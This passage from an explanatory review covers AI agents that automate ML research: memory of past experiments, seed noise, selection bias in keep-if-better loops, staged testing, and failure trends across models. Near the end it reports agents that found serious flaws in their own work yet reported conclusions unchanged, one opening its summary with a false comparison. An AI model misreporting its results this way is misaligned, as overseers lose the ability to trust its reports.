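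Near the end, the agent accepted a new kind of attention block and then tried five variations of it, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a fundamentally different approach, but its next proposal was another variation. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute such behaviour mainly to the keep-or-revert rule, and partly to the agent's caution after failures. They point out that the share of ideas involving new code rose from 5 to 76 percent between the first two stages, although the agent was the same. But at that point the humans also gave it access to research papers, allowed it to edit code and rewrote its instructions, all at once.

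This was one run of one agent on one problem. Nobody repeated it, tried a different rule or gave a human researcher the same task, so the run can't show how much of the long plateau came from the rule, the agent or a shortage of good ideas left to find.

### Which history helps an agent choose its next run?

An agent with a complete log still has to judge which idea to try next. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) tested whether this judgement stays accurate as a session goes on. They built 366 pairs of edits with known results from the logs of an automated system working on 39 machine-learning tasks. In 296 pairs, both edits started from the same code and only one improved the score. In the other 70, both edits improved the score, and the right answer was the one with the larger gain.

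Three language models saw each pair, with a rationale for each edit but no results, and picked the edit they expected to help more. They judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and an answer counted only if they picked the same edit both times. Without any history, they were right on 82.8 percent of answered pairs from early in a session. This fell to 56.9 percent, not far above guessing, once the code contained three or more accepted edits, although the models answered more of these late pairs (85 percent, compared with 76 percent of the early ones).

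Ji and Ding then gave the models different kinds of history for the same late pairs:

| History shown | Pairs answered | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 56.9% |
| Everything tried so far | 80% | 70.8% |
| Written reflections on earlier attempts | 90% | 74.1% |
| A summary | 78% | 80.9% |
| Similar earlier edits only | 77% | 83.5% |

For the last row, a program searched the log for edits whose descriptions resembled the candidate's. It showed the model one line for each, with the change and whether it had worked. This made the model's late judgements as good as its early ones.

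The advantage over a plain summary is only 2.6 points, which is small given that repeated runs of the test differ by 1.7. Over early and late pairs together, the full history does almost as well as the focused one, at 82.0 percent compared with 82.3. Memory may not be the only reason late pairs are harder, since good edits become rarer as a script improves. That could explain part of the drop from 82.8 percent, but not the differences between the table's rows, which all use the same pairs.

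Adding the recorded explanation of why each edit failed lowered the accuracy of the judgement from 83.5 to 80.6 percent. This may be because an agent's explanation is often a guess, which the next reader takes as fact. The log should still contain explanations, because someone checking or reopening a decision needs them, but the agent may not need to see them before every run.

Avoiding edits that resemble past failures doesn't work either. A simple rule that picked the edit least like past failures was right on 47.8 percent of the 23 late pairs it could decide. In one session, lowering the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it to 0.25, 0.30 and then 0.35 helped each time, so the failed run was useful as a reason to try the opposite change.

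Ji and Ding also tested the method in live sessions of 100 experiments, with five sessions per version. On Karpathy's task, the ordinary loop improved the score by an average of 7.1 percent. Proposing five ideas and running the first gave 6.9 percent, comparing the five before choosing gave 8.4 percent, and adding the focused memory gave 10.7 percent. The agent could already read the results log when it proposed ideas, so the last gain seems to come from seeing the relevant entries when it chose one. The live sessions did not include a version with a summary, which might have done about as well. The comparison also counts only training runs, not the 20 extra language model calls needed to choose among five ideas.

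The right amount of history may depend on the model. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) gave agents lessons from their own past attempts at tasks in simulated apps such as email and shopping. DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate rose 9.5 percentage points with all 191 of its lessons, but only 2.9 with a condensed list of 12. Most of the 191 lessons each came from a single episode, the kind of detail a summary leaves out. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with about 29 selected lessons than with all 199.

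### When a good log keeps an agent in place

In Prime Intellect's May experiment, Codex kept a more diligent log than Claude. It read and updated its notes constantly, which made its work easier to audit and to resume after a compaction. But Prime Intellect thinks the log also reinforced Codex's habit of sweeping the same few settings, because once Codex settled on a recipe, it kept documenting and extending it. A new session that opens such a log finds many recent experiments close to the current best recipe and an obvious next value to try. Claude came across Contra-Muon because a restart made it look elsewhere.

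A comparison of two agents isn't enough to establish that the log caused the circling, since Codex also consulted fewer outside sources. But *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) finds a similar risk when agents carry their notes from one task to the next. Across five agents and nine families of tasks, the notes helped agents find better solutions sooner on average. In some cases, though, agents stuck too closely to an old solution or followed it up poorly, and the benefit disappeared. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons.

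The best models in Prime Intellect's August experiment retried failed ideas when the recipe changed, because they treated a failure as evidence about the recipe they had tested the idea in. Claude Opus 5 tuned β2, an averaging constant in the optimizer, again and set a new record. When single changes stopped helping, Claude Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were worse individually but better together, which a strict keep-or-revert loop would miss. One of its late retests saved 31 steps. These models were also better at designing experiments and handling noise, so their lead doesn't show how much retesting helped.

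The Amazon agents gave much the same reason for trying 100 epochs again. A retest is worthwhile if the agent can name a change that is relevant to the original failure. More data or stronger regularization could prevent overfitting, but an unrelated change to the script gives no reason to expect a different result.

Safdar and Saadeldin propose recording the conditions under which each accepted finding held, and scheduling new tests of the most important findings when those conditions change. Nobody has tested this proposal yet. If an agent kept the same notes on rejected ideas, it could search for failures that a new edit might have made out of date. After changing the batch size, for example, it could retry the learning rates it had rejected at the old size without repeating unrelated experiments.

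## How do random seeds mislead agents that compare losses?

Agents often keep or reject an edit based on a difference in the third decimal place of the loss, but changing the random seed can change the loss by as much. Zanolini and Le (2026) demonstrated this in *Who Moved the Frontier?* with an edit that could not help, renaming a variable in a script that trains a small language model. They compared single runs of the edited script with fresh runs of the original, and the edited script scored better in 8 of 20 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. A loop that keeps every edit with a better score would have accepted the change all eight times, and these false gains added up to 0.085 bits per byte.

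### How much the loss varies from run to run

The usual measure of seed noise is σ, the standard deviation of the final losses when one script runs on many seeds. If the losses follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs end within σ of the average and 95 percent within 2σ.

When an agent compares two scripts using one run of each, the difference in loss includes the noise of both runs. The variances of independent runs add, so the difference has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2, or about 1.41σ.

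For the speedrun, σ can be inferred from Prime Intellect's rule for records. The mean of eight runs has a standard deviation of σ/√8. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 passes only if its mean comes out below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 too low, and this should happen about one time in a thousand. On a bell curve, a result that rare lies 3.09 standard deviations below the average. Therefore

σ ≈ 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

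The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, and two identical recipes will differ by less than 0.0036 in 95 percent of comparisons. A difference smaller than that is weak evidence that one recipe is better. These figures are inferred from the rule, not measured. The agents' instructions also included a noise estimate that Prime Intellect calls slightly too large, and if the rule uses the same estimate, the true σ is a little lower.

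Other scripts have quite different noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) measured a σ of 0.0036 for small language models, nearly three times the value inferred for the speedrun. A gain that is convincing on one script can therefore be noise on another. On Karpathy's task, the system in *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept seven changes, each of which lowered the score by 0.0048 to 0.0275 bits per byte.

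On Zanolini and Le's small model, luck could easily produce most of those gains when an agent compares single runs. The model's σ ranged from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte depending on the recipe, so an edit can change the noise as well as the average. Noisier recipes produce lucky results more often. Suppose an agent runs the incumbent and the edited script once each, and keeps the edit only if it wins by at least twice the incumbent's σ. A useless edit passes about 8 percent of the time, but one that also doubles the noise of its own runs passes about 19 percent of the time.

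The simplest way to measure σ is to rerun the unchanged script with several seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that at first compared recipes as though a rerun would give the same score. When the researchers later varied the seed, they found that the variance from training was about twice the variance from the limited number of test questions. Many papers report only the latter.

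An agent can also estimate σ from duplicate runs made for other reasons. If two runs of one recipe differ by *d*, then *d*²/2 is a rough estimate of σ². Averaging this over many recipes gives a good estimate if the recipes are about equally noisy. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* pooled pairs of runs from 15 recipes with five runs of another. Before it had repeats, its only measure of the uncertainty in each ingredient's effect was a rough estimate from the spread of the effects, which was 0.0102. With repeats, the uncertainty came to 0.0013.

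An estimate of σ from five runs is typically off by about 35 percent, and one from twenty runs by about 16 percent. Five runs are still enough to show an agent that a gain of 0.0005 is well within the noise. They can also show that an earlier result was unlucky. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports its main small-model result for seed 42, which turned out to be the worst of five seeds in a later test.

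### How keeping the best score compounds the error

A loop that keeps the best score so far selects for lucky runs, which adds bias to the noise already in each run.

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that have no effect at all. The first edit beats the baseline half the time. The agent keeps the second only if it has the best of three scores, which happens one time in three, and the third only if it has the best of four. The expected number of edits it keeps is

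1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

The log therefore contains about four improvements, all false. The score to beat is now the lowest loss from about 100 runs of effectively the same script. If the losses follow a bell curve, that score is typically 2.5σ below their average, which in the speedrun would be a false gain of about 0.0033.

Next, the agent finds an edit that really improves the loss by σ. The edit's runs are centred σ below the old average, but the record is 2.5σ below it, so a run needs another 1.5σ of luck to beat the record, which happens about 7 percent of the time. An improvement of 2σ beats the record only 31 percent of the time. Noise causes mostly false keeps early in a session and mostly false rejections later. The agent may conclude from the log that it has run out of good ideas, when the real problem is that a lucky seed set the record.

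Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied the same rule with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it raised their score on a small set of questions. The noise there comes from the choice of questions rather than from seeds, but selection works the same way. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

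Hu and Tang also describe "lock-in", in which an incumbent's lucky score can become a hidden threshold that later rewrites must beat. Their evidence fits this. With 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, while a model without lock-in predicted 9.7. But Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and the later rewrites may have shared some of the incumbent's luck.

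Rerunning the incumbent for every comparison removes the lucky record, but also the threshold. If the agent still keeps any edit that scores better, and every edit makes the loss worse by σ, noise will make the edited script score better in 24 percent of comparisons. After 100 edits, the agent has kept 24 and made the loss worse by 24 × 0.0013, or 0.031. The log shows 24 improvements averaging about 0.0011, for a total gain of 0.026.

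The agent therefore needs a margin, and its size depends on the edits as well as on the noise. Suppose the true effects of an agent's edits follow a bell curve, with an average that makes the loss worse by *h* and a standard deviation of *s*. If the measured difference has noise *e*, then the expected effect of an edit is positive only when its measured gain exceeds

*h* × *e*² / *s*².

Hu and Tang apply this standard result to such loops. For example, if *h* and *s* are both 0.002, then with one speedrun run of each script, *e* is 0.0018 and the agent should require a gain of about 0.0017. With eight runs of each, the required gain falls to about 0.0002. The agent should keep every edit that scores better only if the average edit does no harm, but most edits to a well-tuned script do some harm.

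The recorded gains are also too large on average, even when the edits are good, because an edit whose runs were unlucky is less likely to be logged. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zanolini and Le simulated a series of accepted changes and found that the runs used to accept them showed a total gain of 6.97 bits per byte, while the true total was 3.19. Their remedy is to measure each accepted change again on new runs, which gives an unbiased estimate because luck in the first runs does not carry over.

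A false gain does more harm once the agent starts to build on it. *Build, Don't Play* (2026), which describes agents developing a player for a video game, uses the term "false findings" for noise that agents record as results and then let guide their later work. According to *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents that find an early win often spend the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it. If the win was luck, the agent is tuning the wrong recipe, and tuning the seed adds more luck to the result.

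### How the speedrun agents handled noise

Prime Intellect's August experiment is the best evidence on whether agents notice this noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate in its instructions. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 of them, the agent also discovered the smaller variation between reruns with the same seed, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned in the instructions.

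Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after a test on one seed, and discarded small gains that individually fell below the acceptance threshold. With a σ of 0.0013, an idea that lowers the loss by 0.001 will look worse than the incumbent in about 29 percent of single-run comparisons, even if the incumbent's score was not lucky. If an agent tests three such ideas from one family on the same unlucky seed, all three can easily fail and seem to form a pattern.

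The published traces include some borderline cases. In one, Kimi K3 tried to improve the polynomial that Muon uses to bring the singular values of each update close to 1. With the standard coefficients, these values fell between 0.68 and 1.13. K3 found coefficients that narrowed the range to between 0.9991 and 1.0009 in a precise calculation, then tried the new coefficients in a training run. The loss was 3.28895, compared with 3.28684 for the standard version, and K3 rejected the change.

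If those two losses came from independent runs, a gap of 0.0021 or more would appear between identical recipes about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made two similar attempts, which raised the loss by 0.016 and 0.0028. The larger increase is nearly nine standard deviations and needs no second run to confirm it, but the smaller one is only 1.5. Neither agent was necessarily wrong to move on, since a change that only matches the current best recipe isn't worth much. But single runs don't show that the changes with small loss gaps are harmful, so logging them as harmful would overstate the evidence.

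The best agents measured noise, but the strongest models also chose better experiments and wrote fewer bugs, so the association doesn't show how much the noise measurements contributed to their success. Single sessions are also a poor test of this, because two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is more than the 31 steps Claude Fable 5 gained from one of its notable late improvements.

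### Comparing two scripts on the same seed

When an agent gives two scripts the same seed, part of their luck is shared. Both may start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, so a seed that is bad for one tends to be bad for the other. If ρ is the correlation between their losses, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With independent seeds, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is 1.41σ, as before. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.45σ. In the speedrun, that would reduce the noise in a comparison from 0.0018 to 0.0006. Achieving the same reduction with independent seeds would take ten times as many runs.

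These made-up losses show the effect:

| Seed | Incumbent | Edited script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2812 | 3.2803 | −0.0009 |
| 2 | 3.2836 | 3.2829 | −0.0007 |
| 3 | 3.2821 | 3.2811 | −0.0010 |
| Mean | 3.2823 | 3.2814 | −0.0009 |

An agent that compares only the two mean losses can't tell whether the edit helped, because the means differ by 0.0009 while each script's loss varies by 0.0012 from seed to seed. But when both scripts run with the same seed, the edited one has a lower loss by nearly the same amount every time.

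Several models in the August experiment redesigned their screening to use shared seeds, but it is easy to stop sharing seeds by accident. In one trace, an agent compared four values of weight decay by assigning them in turn to the eight trials of a record run, two trials per value. If every trial has its own seed, as the record rule suggests, no two values were tested on the same seed, and the comparison got none of the benefit of pairing.

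How much a shared seed helps depends on the edit. A small change to the learning rate doesn't change the starting weights or the data order, so ρ, the correlation between the two scripts' losses across seeds, can be high. A new layer can change the starting weights of later layers, and then ρ falls. An edit can also help on some seeds and hurt on others, which lowers ρ even if the agent sets up the runs carefully. The agent can check how much sharing seeds helps by running both scripts on several shared seeds and computing the spread of the differences in loss.

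Two GPU runs with the same seed can also produce different losses. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. The parts of a GPU don't always finish in the same order, so sums can differ slightly between runs, and these differences grow over thousands of training steps. They stay well below the seed noise in the speedrun, but may not elsewhere. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that pretraining losses are not reproducible from run to run, and reports a deviation of up to 0.0082 for a rerun with the same seed.

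Luck can still mislead an agent that runs every comparison on one shared seed, though the effect is harder to notice. An agent that makes 500 comparisons on seed 42 selects the edits that work on seed 42. Some of them may do nothing on other seeds, and rerunning them on seed 42 won't reveal this. Using several shared seeds reduces the risk, and the final result needs a test on seeds not used in the search.

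### An audit on fresh seeds

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built such a test into a research loop at MIT. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tunes a script that trains a small network to steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. The agent may change only settings such as the learning rate, the size of the network and the number of example flights. In one task, the spacecraft must reach a target, and the score is its average final distance from the target in metres. In the other, it must dock without entering a forbidden zone, and the score adds a penalty for entering it. Lower scores are better in both tasks.

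During the search, the agent runs each configuration once. The audit comes afterwards:

1. Run the baseline on ten seeds to measure its average and σ.
2. Rerun the agent's best few configurations on ten fresh seeds. Accept the winner only if its new average beats the baseline's by at least 2σ and, in the docking task, if every run stays safe.
3. Undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which of them matter. If several seem useless, remove them all together and test the result again.

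Both tasks passed easily:

| | Rendezvous (metres) | Docking (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Agent's best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Accepted configuration, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Improvement over baseline | 15.0σ | 5.2σ |

Gains this large would have been obvious without an audit, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gate separates small improvements from luck. The more useful finding is that the fresh seeds changed the winner in both tasks. In the docking task, keep-if-better would have chosen the configuration with the best single run, 0.33, but that configuration averaged 0.61 on the new seeds and varied widely. A larger network did better, averaging 0.38 with much less variation.

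The third step found that only the number of example flights and the length of training mattered for docking. A simpler recipe with just those two edits still beat the baseline by about 5σ. The learning rate had also seemed to matter under an earlier noise estimate, which used fewer seeds.

In the rendezvous task, four of the nine edits appeared to do nothing individually, but removing all four raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. Jain and Linares conclude that the four matter only in combination, but some may have mattered individually too. They treat any effect smaller than 0.13 metres, half the baseline's σ of 0.26 metres, as no effect. The finished recipe varies by only 0.007 metres, so an edit could change the error by several times the recipe's own noise and still count as useless. Measuring σ again on the improved recipe would settle whether any of the four mattered individually.

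Combined effects take many runs to measure in any case. To find out whether two edits help each other, an agent has to compare the script with both edits, with each one alone and with neither. With one run of each, the noise is 2σ. Zanolini and Le calculate that measuring a combined effect of 1 percent of the score on their own noisy script would take about 132 runs.

The 2σ gate suits a finished result better than a single edit. If a speedrun agent applied it to every edit, with ten runs of each version, an edit that really improves the loss by σ would pass only about 1 percent of the time. A recipe can consist largely of edits that small.

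### How many runs to spend on each idea

Testing every idea on many seeds would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would leave fewer runs for other ideas. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for their 10,000 runs in May, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. Running every idea eight times would have taken about 11 GPU-hours per idea, so the same number of runs would have covered only 1,250 ideas.

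The strongest models in the August experiment tested in stages. They screened ideas with one run, repeated borderline results on three seeds, and ran all eight only when they judged it worthwhile based on their estimate of the noise.

A worked example shows why this is efficient. Suppose an agent has 400 ideas, of which 20 lower the loss by 2σ and 380 do nothing, and it already knows the incumbent's average well. At each stage, an idea survives if the new runs beat that average by at least σ:

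| Stage | Runs needed | Useful ideas left | Useless ideas left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20 | 380 |
| One run each | 400 | 17 | 60 |
| Two more runs each | 154 | 16 | 5 |
| Five more runs each | 101 | 15 | 0 |

The agent finds 15 of the 20 useful ideas with 655 runs. If it gave every idea eight runs from the start, the same 655 runs would cover only 82 ideas, about four of them useful. If it stopped after the first stage and kept everything that passed, nearly four in five of the edits it kept would be useless. A single run is therefore reasonable for choosing which ideas to test further, but too unreliable for concluding that an edit helps.

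Each stage has to count only its new runs. A useless idea that passes the first screen has beaten the average by about 1.5σ on that run. If the agent included that run in an average of three, the idea would start the second stage with an undeserved lead of about 0.5σ.

A similar calculation can help the agent decide when to make a record attempt. Suppose three runs of a recipe average 3.2790, which is below the target of 3.28 but above the 3.27859 that the eight-run mean has to beat. With a σ of 0.0013, and no other reason to expect the recipe to do better or worse, the attempt would pass about a third of the time. If the three runs average 3.2775, it would pass nearly 90 percent of the time. The step count of a record also depends on how strict the test is. The public contest accepted the tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test.

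Stricter rules for accepting changes don't necessarily make a whole session more productive. Hu and Tang compared keep-if-better with two more careful rules in loops that rewrote prompts. One rule used a margin calibrated on earlier runs, and the other chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Neither produced better final instructions than keep-if-better over a full session. Confirming a rewrite on half of the questions leaves only half for choosing it, which offsets some of the benefit of caution. Nobody has run the same comparison on training scripts.

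They could still correct the reported gain by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were off by about 6 points. An agent that edits a training script can do the same by running its baseline and final version on fresh seeds. This takes perhaps 16 runs at the end of a session and doesn't slow the search.

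Staged testing works best when there are many ideas and the good ones have large effects. A first screen that requires a gain of σ rejects half of the ideas whose true gain is exactly σ, and more than two thirds of those whose true gain is half that. To keep more of these ideas, the agent can lower the threshold, use shared seeds or keep a list of near misses to test again. Prime Intellect observed that the best agents kept weak signals long enough to check them.

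Testing near misses together can also save runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an edit that lowers the loss by 0.5σ takes about 32 runs of each version before the gain is twice its standard error. Four such edits, if their effects add up, lower the loss by 2σ together and take about two runs of each version. The result doesn't show which of the four helped, so the agent may accept a useless or harmful edit along with the others. To find it, the agent would have to remove the edits one at a time, which again takes many runs because each effect is small.

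## Which failures have faded as models improved, and which have persisted?

To show that a failure has faded, researchers would have to give successive models the same task, harness and budget, run each model many times and count how often the failure occurs. If the failure rate drops from 30 to 15 percent of runs with a new model, a study needs about 120 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If each run takes a day on eight GPUs, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours per model.

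The available studies each lack part of this design. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight. But a person can catch a model's mistakes, so the speed-up doesn't show which failures became rarer.

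### Successive models on the same speedrun

The best comparison of agents working alone is Prime Intellect's August 2026 speedrun experiment, with 153 runs of 18 models. The company started at least three runs of most models and, after about a day, continued only the most promising one. Claude Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, closing 81.7 percent of the gap between the baseline of 3,290 and the best human result of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 followed with 2,920 and Kimi K3 with 2,930. Kimi K2.7 reached only 3,240, and GLM 5.3 set no record.

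In four model families, an older and a newer model used the same coding tool. These are their results in steps:

| Older and newer model | After 24 hours | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 | 3,180 and 3,045 | 3,018 and 2,920 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,234 and 3,160 | 3,234 and 3,042 |
| Kimi K2.7 and K3 | 3,240 and 3,135 | 3,240 and 2,974 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 3,160 and no figure | 3,120 and 3,220 |

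The results after 24 hours are the fairer comparison, because the best runs differed in length. GPT-5.5's best run lasted 1.1 days and GPT-5.6 Sol's lasted 6.1 days. Grok 4.6's lasted only 0.6 days, which may be why it seems to have got worse.

Luck also affects these figures. Two runs of the same model typically end up 54 steps apart after a day. If each figure is the best of three such runs, two equally good models would differ by more than 100 steps about one time in twenty. Opus's improvement of 135 steps is unlikely to be luck, and Kimi's 105 is borderline. GPT's 74 could easily be luck on its own, but all three families are unlikely to have improved this much by chance.

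Fewer honest failures are probably a large part of the improvement in scores. Better ideas could also raise scores, but Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came up with similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The models differed mainly in how they ran experiments and read the results, including their own crashes and unlucky seeds. Prime Intellect drew this conclusion from reading the agents' traces, and it doesn't give failure rates for each model.

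The tests that developers report in system cards, the documents published with new models, don't fill this gap. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's test has an agent optimize a model on a machine without GPUs, and OpenAI's gives an agent one GPU for less than a day of speedrunning. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR wanted to judge how much the model would accelerate AI research, which doesn't require counting each kind of failure.

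### Crashes

Crashes have declined most clearly. *RECLAIM* gave four agents the same simple harness and asked them to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. Some papers came with code, data and trained weights, while for others the agent had to write the code. Each agent tried each paper once. A language model read the 400 runs and gave most of them one of nine labels.

The two stronger agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, and the two weaker ones were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. This is how their runs ended:

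| Main outcome | Weaker agents (200 runs) | Stronger agents (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 43 | 20 |
| Ran a different experiment | 27 | 19 |
| Ended before producing a number | 25 | 6 |
| Failed at installing the software | 19 | 5 |
| Measured the wrong model or data | 17 | 21 |
| Never launched an experiment | 6 | 7 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 5 | 4 |
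| Ran correctly but missed the target | 23 | 53 |
| Reproduced the result | 23 | 49 |
| No label | 12 | 16 |

The first four failures are rarer in the stronger agents, although the drop from 27 to 19 could be chance. Installation problems and runs that ended without a number together fell from 44 to 11. Much of that difference comes from weaknesses of individual models. Qwen had 19 of the 31 runs that ended without a number. MiniMax had 11 of the 24 installation failures, several because packages had no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors.

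DeepSeek ran into the same missing packages. It built the package from source for one paper, but for another it substituted its own untested version, and the grading program disqualified the result. So an agent that gets past a crash can produce a silent failure instead.

*RECLAIM* compares stronger and weaker models, which isn't the same as comparing newer and older ones. It also leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost.

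Older studies support the idea that crashes have declined, though they used different tasks. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, tested o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven research engineering tasks, and most of the agents' solutions brought no improvement. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 speedrun study found many broken scripts, while Kampa and colleagues' 2026 tests had few failed runs, which fits the same trend.

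Technical faults are still common in longer projects. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks from seven sciences to each of eight pairs of model and harness. The agents had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review their own work. An AI judge then checked the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure and found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. Engineering faults made up only 7.9 percent of these, but that is still more than one per run on average.

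In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) call today's agents reliable at carrying out training. Across 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench, the agents improved the model on all seven tests on average, and they could find and repair their own errors. But Lim and colleagues could verify a training job in only 900 of the runs, so "reliable" describes the agents that started training better than it describes all of them.

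### Work that runs to the end but is wrong

The evidence on silent failures is mixed. In *RECLAIM*, the stronger agents were less than half as likely as the weaker ones to build on a method they had never checked, but slightly more likely to measure the wrong model or data.

The second result could arise because stronger agents crash less, since an agent that fails to install its software can't measure the wrong model. If we leave out the unlabelled runs and those that stopped before producing a number, 138 runs remain for the weaker agents and 166 for the stronger ones. In these runs, both groups measured the wrong thing about 12 percent of the time. The stronger agents were still better at checking, leaving methods unchecked in 12 percent of their runs, compared with 31 percent for the weaker agents.

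The individual models don't follow a simple pattern either. Muse Spark measured the wrong thing 15 times, DeepSeek 6 times and Qwen, one of the weaker agents, only 4 times. On seven papers, a file released with the model gave a different setting from the one in the paper, so even a careful agent could have been misled.

Strong agents can find subtle bugs in other people's code. DeepSeek found one while reproducing LayerNorm Scaling, a method for stabilizing deep networks. Users turn the method on with the setting `LNS`, but the released script converted this to `lns` and then compared it with `LNS`, so the method never ran. DeepSeek compared the script with an older copy, corrected the check and confirmed that the method now changed the network's output before starting the training run.

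The final score would probably not have exposed this bug. The target was a perplexity of 25.76 (perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better). DeepSeek reached 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. Both are within 5 percent of the target, which *RECLAIM* normally accepts.

Agents don't always act on the problems they find. In 82.5 percent of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent recognized that its baseline was broken but didn't make the one-line change that could have fixed it, and it opened its summary with the false comparison.

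Not all of these failures are honest. An agent that knowingly presents a false result is being dishonest, but one that mentions the flaw in a later section may have failed to connect it with the headline result. Fei and colleagues' figure doesn't separate the two cases. Their human annotators also agreed less often about these failures than about ones that leave a contradiction in the files.

### Stopping early and staying with the first plan

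Stopping too soon is still common. In *RECLAIM*, every agent left most of its GPU hours unused, though the two stronger agents used more (26 and 22 percent) than the two weaker ones (16 and 10 percent). On the dozen papers that needed the most compute, the agents used about 6 percent of their hours and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. More hours alone probably wouldn't have helped much, since the agents didn't use most of the hours they had.

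Idle sessions like Claude Opus 4.7's in May may have become rarer in the speedrun, but a change of harness could explain that. In August, the harness repeated the goal when the agent got stuck. The company also changed other rules because earlier models had killed runs too soon, so we can't tell from the August results whether the newer models would have kept going without help.

Agents also rarely change their overall approach. Lim and colleagues found that agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1 percent) from one training run to the next. They counted a new training method, data source or sequence of stages as a change of strategy, but not a new learning rate or a bug fix.

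The first strategy tried depended more on the agent than on the task. For every combination of benchmark and starting model, Claude Code usually began by training all of the model's weights, while Codex usually began by training a small set of weights, which takes less compute.

Rarely changing strategy isn't necessarily a failure, since the current strategy may be working. To test whether the agents were missing something better, Lim and colleagues took one unfinished run on each of three benchmarks and told the agent to try a specific alternative. The alternative outperformed the original run every time, by up to 17.4 percentage points. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it always kept its plan.

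The researchers made only three such comparisons, and they chose both the moment and the alternative. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for newer models. On the speedrun, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 went back to rejected ideas when their recipe changed. But most of those changes adjusted an optimizer, which Lim and colleagues wouldn't count as a new strategy.

An agent can also see what matters most and still work on something else. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, the score was the average over six physics problems. The agent scored −12.1 on one of them and wrote that this problem dominated the result. It made one more attempt at that problem, then turned to one it had already solved well and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which raised the average by 0.07. An earlier improvement on the bad problem, from −15.7 to −12.1, had raised the average by 0.6.

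Models seem to be improving more slowly at choosing what to work on than at carrying out tasks with a clear score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but models were weaker when a task required judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* gives an early answer of "No". Both results fit the pattern in Lim and colleagues' runs, though neither is about training scripts specifically.

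### Lost records and misread noise

Better records help agents but don't always stop them from repeating mistakes. Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its results. With all three aids, the agent closed 75 percent of the gap between an untrained model and the developer's own finished version, compared with 66 percent without the journal. But in one experiment, the agent repeated attempts that the journal listed as failures.

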